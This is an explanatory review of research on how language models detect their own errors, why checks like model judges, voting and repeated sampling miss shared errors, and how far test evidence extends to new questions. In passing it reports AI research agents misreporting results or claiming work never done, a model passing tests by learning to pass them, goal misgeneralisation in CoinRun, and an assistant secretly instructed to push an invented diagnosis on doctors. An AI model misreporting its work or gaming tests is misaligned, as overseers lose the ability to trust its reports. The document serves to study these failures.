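To build a probe, researchers run a model on many questions, record its activations, and look for a pattern that separates one group of cases from another. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest versions. They averaged the activations for questions a model went on to answer correctly (*μ*₁) and for those it got wrong (*μ*₀). The difference between the averages gives a direction, *w*, and the probe scores a new question by how far its activations, *h*, lie along that direction:

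*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

Here *m* is the midpoint between the two averages. The researchers recorded the activations after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything, so a probe like this can flag a likely error before the model makes it.

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether models' activations distinguish familiar names from unknown ones, and whether models use that information when they answer. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described how cooperative speakers balance being informative with being truthful. Someone who isn't sure where the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper was born can retreat from "Victoria" to "Australia", which is less informative but more likely to be true.

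The researchers used Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They replaced the names of real people, companies and products with invented ones. In a sample they checked against the training text, the typical real name appeared hundreds of times and the typical invented one at most twice. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each name. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9.

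The models made little use of this signal in their answers. Given an invented person, they still usually completed "was born in" with a specific place. A second probe could predict from the activations whether the next words would be specific or general, so the activations contained that information as well as the signal. Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models assigned to a true general completion and a false specific one. The larger models assigned a higher probability to the false specific one, while the smallest assigned a higher probability to the general one. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models have learned more from online text, which usually gives specifics.

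Pythia models were only pretrained, so nobody had trained them to decline or to answer more vaguely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, features that respond to familiar names affect whether the model declines. Cencerrado and colleagues also found that models' probe scores were usually low when they answered "I don't know". Finetuning can evidently connect the signal to the answer, at least in part.

A probe for unknown names would also miss questions about an obscure fact connected with a familiar name, such as the title of a minor paper by Andrej Karpathy.

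### The activations show recall, not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored associations, which can lead to both true and false answers. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper treats as correct. If the model also gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, it is using the same learned association, but the answer is wrong.

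To test whether an error was associated with the subject, researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They classed the error as associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

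The best probe detected Llama's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but its associated errors with only 0.69. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49, no better than chance, for associated ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Errors were sorted into the two types using the flow of information from the name, which could explain part of the gap for probes that read that flow. That explanation is weaker for the other probes, which showed a similar gap.

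The mix of errors also changed with the subject's popularity. Among the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the shares were 34% and 14%. Popular subjects had fewer errors overall, but associated errors, the kind that probes miss, made up 29% of them, compared with about 1% for the least-viewed subjects.

Training models to refuse had the same limitation. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of questions that produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it instead on questions that had produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

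Even a perfect detector of missing knowledge would miss many errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that in 61% of one Claude configuration's errors, the model answered correctly when asked about each of the two relevant facts separately. Models also make confident errors despite knowing the answer.

### Do probes work on new topics?

Researchers train a probe on questions whose answers they already know. To be useful beyond those questions, it has to work on topics outside its training set, and results so far are mixed.

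Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia questions. It also predicted errors on questions about the locations of cities, the birth years of notable people and Olympic medals, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Training on as few as 160 trivia questions gave good results. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe's predictions were close to chance no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on.

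Despite that failure, mathematics may have a signal of its own, different from the one for facts. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a probe for mathematical problems predicted, with an AUROC of 0.78, whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B would succeed on GSM8K problems. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new question sets from the same field, but not consistently when they moved from facts to mathematics.

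Other transfers failed more broadly. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on small groups of neurons in five models, using six fields that included law, finance and moral judgement. The average AUROC was 0.78 when a classifier was tested in the field it was trained on and 0.56 in other fields. Some of the tasks, such as judging whether a financial sentence is positive or negative, have little to do with recalling facts, so the test shows that one classifier can't cover every kind of wrong answer but is weaker evidence about new facts in a familiar field.

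A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on a popular dataset with three tasks. One of the models hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into prose, and in about half of its answers on the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every answer from the structured-data task, without checking for errors, had an AUROC of 0.71. The leading detector scored 0.73 to 0.75. A simple probe fell from 0.80 on this dataset to 0.51 on another. The three tasks in the first dataset supplied the source text, so many of the errors concerned that text and not what the model had learned in training.

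When a probe fails on new material, either it learned the wrong pattern or the signal itself has faded. To test which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typing errors, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered statements. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. In every model family tested, even the new probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as perplexity rose.

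The signal faded even for questions that the models answered correctly in their original form. Rewording causes few errors in strong models, so an unfamiliar presentation may weaken the warning signal more than it reduces accuracy. Nobody has shown this for the strongest models, though, because Haller and colleagues tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

Other evidence suggests that some signals carry over to new kinds of text. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, studied two reasons why a model may be unsure of the next word. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is one right answer, and an unsure model lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable. The researchers trained probes on a small model to predict when a much larger one would be confident. Confidence in the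 larger model where the small one is unsure suggests that the small one lacks knowledge the larger one has. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles had an AUROC above 0.9 on similar text and above 0.8 on computer code.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe that reads all of a model's layers together transfers better than probes that read one layer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's activations also detected invented names, dates and citations in text by other models. This makes them useful as detectors, but it also means they respond partly to whether text looks false, whichever model wrote it, and not only to a model's awareness of its own limits.

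### Where each signal weakens

On familiar questions, repeated sampling misses errors that the model makes consistently, and probes are also less accurate on these errors. On questions beyond the model's knowledge, repeated sampling works as long as the guesses vary, but a model that always makes the same default guess will look certain. Probes work well for unknown names but are unreliable when the kind of task changes. Hedging is a weak signal whether or not the question is complete, and abstention depends heavily on how developers trained the model.

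Among questions with known answers, edge questions are the largest gap in this research, because none of these studies tested the signals on altered riddles or similar traps. The closest comparison is associated errors, in which a familiar name brings up an answer that doesn't fit the question. Results on those errors suggest that all the signals would be weak on edge questions. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model every riddle ten times, so their data could at least show how often the same wrong answer recurs.

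There are almost no data on whether models can recognize the limits of their knowledge on open research questions. Researchers can't label a model's answers as right or wrong until someone knows the answer, so they can't train a probe on such questions or calculate its AUROC. Semantic entropy needs no labels, but it works on short claims. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to biographies by splitting them into single claims and asking several questions about each. An overstated conclusion in a research paper is harder to isolate this way, because the fault lies in how the claim relates to the experiments. Research agents also often note a serious flaw without correcting it, so a better warning signal alone would not prevent those errors.

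## Which safety mechanisms suit which kind of error?

Checks that compare a model's answers with one another catch errors that vary from answer to answer but miss errors that repeat. To catch a repeated error, a check needs something the model did not produce, such as a document, a proof checker, a log or a reviewer who knows the subject. The mix of varying and repeated errors differs between kinds of question, so a check that works well on familiar questions can miss many more errors on unfamiliar ones, even if the model is wrong equally often on both.

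### How many errors get past a check

The share of all answers that are wrong and get past a check is:

undetected errors = *E* × Σ *s*ₖ *m*ₖ

Here *E* is the error rate, *s*ₖ is the share of errors of kind *k*, and *m*ₖ is the chance that the check misses an error of that kind.

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a check catches 90% of random errors but only 20% of systematic ones. The table compares two mixes of errors.

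| | 80% of errors are random | 30% of errors are random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors missed | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Systematic errors missed | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Share of errors missed | 24% | 59% |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all answers | 1.2% | 2.95% |

With the second mix, more than twice as many errors go undetected. Even if a better model halved the error rate to 2.5%, that mix would still leave about 1.5% of answers wrong and undetected, more than the 1.2% in the first column.

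The formula doesn't count false alarms. A check that rejected every answer would let no errors through, so a fair comparison must also count the correct answers each check rejects.

### When the model lacks the fact

Retrieval means searching for documents and giving them to the model with the question. It suits recall failures and facts missing from the training data, but only if the search finds the right document. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model scored 86.1 out of 100 when the search results included the right passage and 54.3 when they did not. It could abstain, but did so on only 10% to 13% of questions, depending on the question set.

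Facts a model remembers from training can interfere with how it uses the passages it is given. Cohen and colleagues trained a second model on the same text but replaced most names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as "PERSON184". This model learned almost no facts about named things, so it had to rely on the passages. It scored 89.4 with the right passage and 62.7 without it, and abstained on 17% to 20% of questions. Nobody has shown that this works for large models, which would lose much useful knowledge.

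Incomplete search results can be worse than a failed search. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports that partial evidence can increase confident false answers. When the passages were insufficient, the model also tended to answer from memory, giving the same answer each time, unless its instructions limited it to the passages. A source about a similar problem can also mislead a model, as happened when Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related physics paper. If nobody knows the answer to a question, a search can find only background material.

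Training a model to abstain suits errors that come from guessing about unfamiliar subjects. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that leading models almost never abstained when they should have. Some newer models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, do much better.

Cheang and colleagues measured refusal rates for Llama that can be used in the formula. After training, the model refused 82% of questions that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors, which draw on what it learned about the subject. The table combines these rates with the mix of errors for obscure and well-known subjects.

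| | Least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia | Most-viewed subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unassociated errors, as a share of answers | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors, as a share of answers | 1% | 14% |
| Error rate | 95% | 48% |
| Share of errors that abstention would miss | 19% | 34% |
| Undetected errors, as a share of answers | 18% | 16% |

The error rate is half as high for well-known subjects, but almost as many errors get through. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same refusal rates for both groups. The model also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, which would be about 15 of the 52 correct answers per hundred questions on well-known subjects.

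### Asking the same model again

Semantic entropy and similar methods are suited to detecting guesses that change from one attempt to the next. They miss more errors when a model more often makes the same mistake every time.

Wang and colleagues measured how often unanimous answers are wrong in a medical question-answering system that asks the small model Qwen3-8B every question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight first answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

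*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted when the model answered ten more times. Among answers that a model gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement between attempts was hardly better than chance as a signal of error, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The spread of the last layer's probability over possible words was a better but still modest signal, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

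Thinking before answering makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, so that the weights stayed the same. Each model answered every problem eight times. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers agree:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

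Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is how many of them were *a*. If a model gives six wrong answers, four B and two C, the result is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) ≈ 0.47.

Thinking raised this figure in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the science questions in GPQA. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice with thinking and at least twice without it.

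But thinking also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user who takes the most common of eight answers therefore still does better with thinking on. However, the user may trust agreement among the answers too much, because a thinking model is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

This seems to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer. But they compared longer and shorter reasoning, while Althoubi compared thinking with no thinking. The studies also use different measures, so a model with an incoherence of 0.9 can still give the same answer every time it is wrong.

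Wang and colleagues tried to expose unanimous errors with a system that searches for evidence against the unanimous answer, gives the model what it finds, and asks the question eight more times. Between 14% and 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, the system would expose 14 to 27 of the 100 unanimous errors on MedQA, but would also cast doubt on 21 to 36 of the 646 correct answers. Outside evidence can catch some errors that repetition can't, but most of the wrong unanimous answers didn't change.

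### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction is the best-known method for turning a model's confidence scores into a guaranteed limit on its error rate. Suppose a developer has 99 questions with known answers. For each one, the developer records a score that is higher when the model gave the right answer a lower probability, such as one minus that probability. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For each new question, the method returns every answer with a score at or below the threshold. The right answer will be on that list at least 90% of the time.

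The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. When the scores of all 100 right answers are ranked together, the new one is equally likely to take any place, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model's scores are poor, though a poor model will return long lists.

When the new questions come from a different source, the 100 places are no longer equally likely. If the questions go beyond the model's knowledge, most of the right answers might score higher than all 99 earlier ones, and the method would leave them off the list. Statisticians call these guarantees "distribution-free" because the questions can follow any distribution, but old and new questions must follow the same one.

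Wang and colleagues use a related method, Learn-then-Test, to decide when their system should answer at all, and they state the same assumption. Their guarantee is:

P(error rate among answered questions ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The developer chooses the limit *α* on the error rate. The number *δ* allows for an unlucky set of calibration questions, which are questions with known answers. With *α* set to 15%, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. If it had answered all of them, its error rate would have been 13.4%, still below the limit. It declined so many because the calibration set was too small to establish that the true rate was below 15%. With more calibration data from the same field, it answered about 90%.

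Their figures also show that a rule can meet such a limit on one set of questions and far exceed it on another. Answering whenever all eight attempts agree would meet the 15% limit on MedQA but would be wrong 79% of the time on the expert-level questions, and no amount of calibration on MedQA would reveal this.

The limit also applies to the average error rate over all questions, not to the rate for each kind. If 10% of the questions are edge questions, a system that gets all of them wrong and everything else right still meets a 10% limit. Calibrating separately for each kind of question solves this, and Wang and colleagues do so for unanimous and disputed answers. But separate calibration requires known answers for every kind of question, which don't exist for open research questions.

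### Do different models make different errors?

A second model can catch the first one's errors only where it doesn't make the same errors itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking at random among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

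Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6% for errors that Llama 3.1 70B shared with Qwen2.5-14B looks more encouraging partly because it also counts questions that Llama answered correctly, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, where two models can differ in more ways than when choosing among three wrong options.

Shared errors make votes between models less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them some model had the correct answer but the vote didn't select it.

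Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied newer models as judges that choose the better of two responses. They calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The table shows results for the same 400 pairs of responses.

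| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six and the five open models, one prompt each | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

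GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three. The strongest judges are therefore the better choice for accuracy, but anyone deciding how far to trust their unanimous verdict has to allow for their shared errors.

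*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows the danger of trusting unanimity. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. But "right" means matching the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some errors may be reasonable readings.

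Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The preference extended to similar models from other companies. A judge that shares a misconception with another model will mark the resulting error as correct.

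Even a different kind of judge may not catch the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect disagreements among the people whose ratings served as the answer key.

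Forecasting is the closest test of whether models share errors on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, so the comparison may not be fair.

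Agreement between models can still be a useful check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a consensus among different models could select better answers than models trained to grade reasoning step by step, as long as the panel's errors were not strongly correlated. None of these studies tested whether the same models' errors are more correlated on unfamiliar material than on familiar material.

### Tests, proofs and records

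Running a program exposes many errors that its author would miss, including calls to software packages that don't exist. But if a model writes both the program and its tests, the tests may overlook the same problems the program does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that tends to produce a certain security flaw also tends not to test for it.

N-version programming, in which several independently written programs do the same job and their outputs are put to a vote, provides evidence for shared blind spots. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independent ones would. Voting among three versions gave only 43% of the improvement that independence would allow, and versions from a single model gave less than 30%. Suppose each program fails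 on 10% of inputs. Voting among three independent programs would cut this to 2.8%, but with only 43% of that improvement, the rate would be about 6.9%. That is still better than a single program, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also found practical gains, even though the same few families of bugs recurred.

A formal proof is much stronger than a set of tests because a sound proof checker catches both random and systematic errors, however new the problem is. But people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they intended.

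When research can't be verified by proof, a reviewer can trace what a paper reports back to the agent's logs and code. This method is suited to catching misattribution and claims of work the agent never did. The reviewer has to confirm that each number came from the right experiment, because even an invented number will usually match something in the files.

Fei and colleagues compared two AI judges that did this kind of work for AutoResearchEval, using 50 research runs that human experts had also examined. The first judge, Claude Opus 5, read only the transcript of each run and gave its verdict in one step. The second was an agent that could open the code, logs and data and run programs. It followed a rubric that required evidence for every problem it reported.

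| | Transcript only, one step | Full files and structured rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall: share of the experts' failures that the judge found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Precision: share of the judge's reported failures that the experts confirmed | 70.2% | 85.4% |

The second judge missed 19.3% of the failures, about half as many as the first, and raised fewer false alarms. Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the files to find failures that a transcript doesn't show. That is plausible, but they changed the files, the rubric and the judge's method together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The experts had also refined the failure definitions on the same 50 runs, which may have made these runs easier to judge than new ones.

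Tracing has an advantage on new questions because the logs exist whether or not anyone knows the answer. But it can't catch a false belief that shaped the whole experiment, and it can easily miss when an agent reports only its best run.

### When experts review the answer

People can catch errors that models share if they know the subject well enough. A Japanese news article, *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* (山下, 2026), describes a test of this by Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital in France. The researchers secretly instructed an AI assistant to suggest an invented disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", as the most likely diagnosis, and 41 doctors then used the assistant to diagnose brain scans.

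Eighteen of the doctors (44%) put the invented disease on their own list of possible diagnoses. All 18 were among the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, and none of the 15 with more training did the same. In the formula's terms, the less experienced doctors missed this error 69% of the time.

Fifteen of the 18 doctors who accepted the invented disease still ranked the correct diagnosis first, with the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in the invented disease was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The assistant raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the disease improved as much as those who didn't. However, the experiment used only one invented disease, and 15 experienced doctors are too few to show that experts never make this error. Even if 18% of such doctors would accept the disease, there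 would be about a 5% chance that none in a group of 15 did.

Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had been trained in using AI.

Doctors may not correct such errors even after seeing the results. The Russian news article *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026) reports two experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. An AI system labelled fictional patients as more or less likely to respond to an unproven drug. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the labels when the outcomes contradicted them, and in one experiment they did not notice that the drug had no effect.

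Human review may add little protection when a non-specialist checks an obscure claim, because the claim may be new to both the reviewer and the model. On an unsolved problem, even a specialist has no known answer to compare with the model's, but can still check the method, the evidence and whether the conclusion follows.

### Combining several checks

Since every check misses something, developers often use several in layers. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together, as Dung and Mai (2026) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

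A small shared weakness can undo most of the benefit. If the ten layers fail independently except for one blind spot that makes them all fail in 1% of cases, they fail together about a hundred million times as often as they would without it.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for training AI systems to behave safely and seven conditions under which they might fail. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods share almost all of their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if safe behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations. These findings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and they concern how AI systems behave, not whether individual answers are correct. But they suggest that unfamiliar situations could make several techniques fail at once.

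The same reasoning applies to checks on answers. In the example where 70% of errors are systematic, the first check let through errors in 2.95% of answers. A second check with the same strengths would only reduce that share to about 2.3%, even if it missed errors independently of the first. A second check with the opposite strengths, which catches 90% of systematic errors and 20% of random ones, would instead reduce it to 0.4%. Repeated sampling therefore combines better with a document search, a proof checker or an expert than with a second method that also relies on the model's own answers.

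The table rates each mechanism against five kinds of error. A † marks a judgement based on how the mechanism works, made without direct evidence.

| | Recall failure | Guess that varies | Falsehood that repeats | Edge error | Misreported research result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Good if the search finds the fact | Good if the search finds the fact | Partial, because models may ignore the source | Weak, because similar sources can mislead † | None † |
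| Trained abstention | Partial † | Good | Weak | Weak † | Untested |
| Repeated sampling | Partial † | Good | Little or none | Weak if the stock answer recurs † | Weak † |
| Review by another model | Partial † | Partial † | Weak if the models share it | Untested | Good with full files and a rubric |
| Software tests | Good for code that the tests cover † | Good for code that the tests cover † | Good if the tests don't share the falsehood † | Good if a test covers the changed detail † | Good for false claims that code works † |
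| Formal proof, for mathematics | Good | Good | Good | Good if the formal statement is the intended one | Covers only the proved statement |
| Tracing numbers to logs | None † | None † | None † | None † | Good for misplaced numbers, weak for selective reporting |
| Expert review | Good within the expert's field † | Good within the expert's field | Weak if the expert shares it † | Good if the expert reads the details † | Weak without the files † |

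## How far can safety evidence from familiar questions be extended to new ones?

A clean test record puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate only for questions like those in the test. To extend that bound to new questions, developers need either graded tests on those questions or a good reason to think the model will treat both kinds alike. Nobody can reliably grade answers to most open research questions, so for these developers have to rely mainly on such reasons, and experiments have shown several ways they can be wrong.

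### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its safety tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 0.1%. A developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. When a model passes every test, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million tests.

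This holds only if the questions in real use come from the same source as the tests. Suppose 5% of them are of a kind that the tests left out. The model might fail on every one of those, so the limit becomes:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

More tests of the old kind hardly help, because they can't bring the limit below 5%. But if the developer also runs 300 tests of the new kind and the model passes them all, its failure rate on that kind is at most 1%, and the overall limit falls to about 0.15%. (Confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower, at least 90%, because either of the two limits could be wrong.)

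A general inequality covers any change in the questions. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits it to Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new sources in the probability of any set of questions and answers. In the example, questions of the untested kind make up 0% of the tests and 5% of real use, so *d* is 0.05 and the limit is again 5.1%.

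The inequality becomes useless once *d* is larger than the failure rate a developer can accept. If the new questions have nothing in common with the old ones, *d* is 1 and the upper limit on the failure rate is at least 100%, which rules nothing out. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that this distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from samples. For example, almost every long question is unique, so counting matching texts would make any two sets look completely different.

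The inequality is also too pessimistic, because it allows for a model that fails on every new question. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, so actual error can be far below the limit. Researchers have derived tighter limits that count only the differences that matter to a given type of model. But these limits include another term, the combined error of the best single model on the old and new questions. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating that term usually requires some new questions with known answers, which open research can't supply.

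### Correcting for a known difference

When developers know how real use differs from their tests, they can correct for the difference. The method in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sorts test cases into classes and weights each class by how often it is expected to occur in use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of familiar questions and 20% of edge questions. Its average failure rate is 2.9% in a test with 10% edge questions, but the reweighted rate is 10.5% if half of the questions in real use are edge questions. Reweighting can't help with a class that has no test cases, because there is no failure rate to weight.

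Developers can also estimate how much their tests have missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a limit on the probability that the next input will cause a failure not yet seen in testing. Developers can stop testing once this limit drops below a threshold they chose in advance. The method assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs or differ from them in a known way.

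Safety certificates based on such statistics have the same scope. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a specified range of inputs, and its method needs a separate detector to flag anything outside that range. For a language model, the detector would have to flag questions that go beyond what the model learned in training, and the available warning signals are probably weak on questions that look familiar but aren't.

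Even a large, representative sample isn't enough to extend safety evidence to new questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that the model must have passed because it has some general safety property, not because it learned to pass the tests. No sample size guarantees this, because a model that has learned to pass a certain kind of test will pass more tests of that kind.

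### Skill can carry over when the goal does not

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left side of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it to demonstrate experimentally, for the first time, what they call goal misgeneralisation. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

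The agent kept its skill on the new levels but did not pursue the goal its developers intended. In the training levels, reaching the coin and running to the right earned exactly the same reward, so even three million tests without a failure on such levels could not have shown which of the two goals the agent had learned.

A success rate can hide this failure even when the coin moves. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins probably lay in the agent's path. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

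A little variety in training greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. However, to add the right variety, someone first had to realise that the coin's position mattered.

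It's hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In similar mazes, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

Brown and Young's study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also gives some reason for hope. They trained agents in mazes to pursue one or two objects in over 100 sequences, then tested them on more than 250 unfamiliar pairs. A simple score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs held out when fitting the scores. Goals from the first stage of training also tended to persist after the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the training history alone. If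 that worked for language models, developers could forecast behaviour on new questions without testing every kind. But a goal in these mazes is just a colour and a shape, and the training of a large model is far more complicated.

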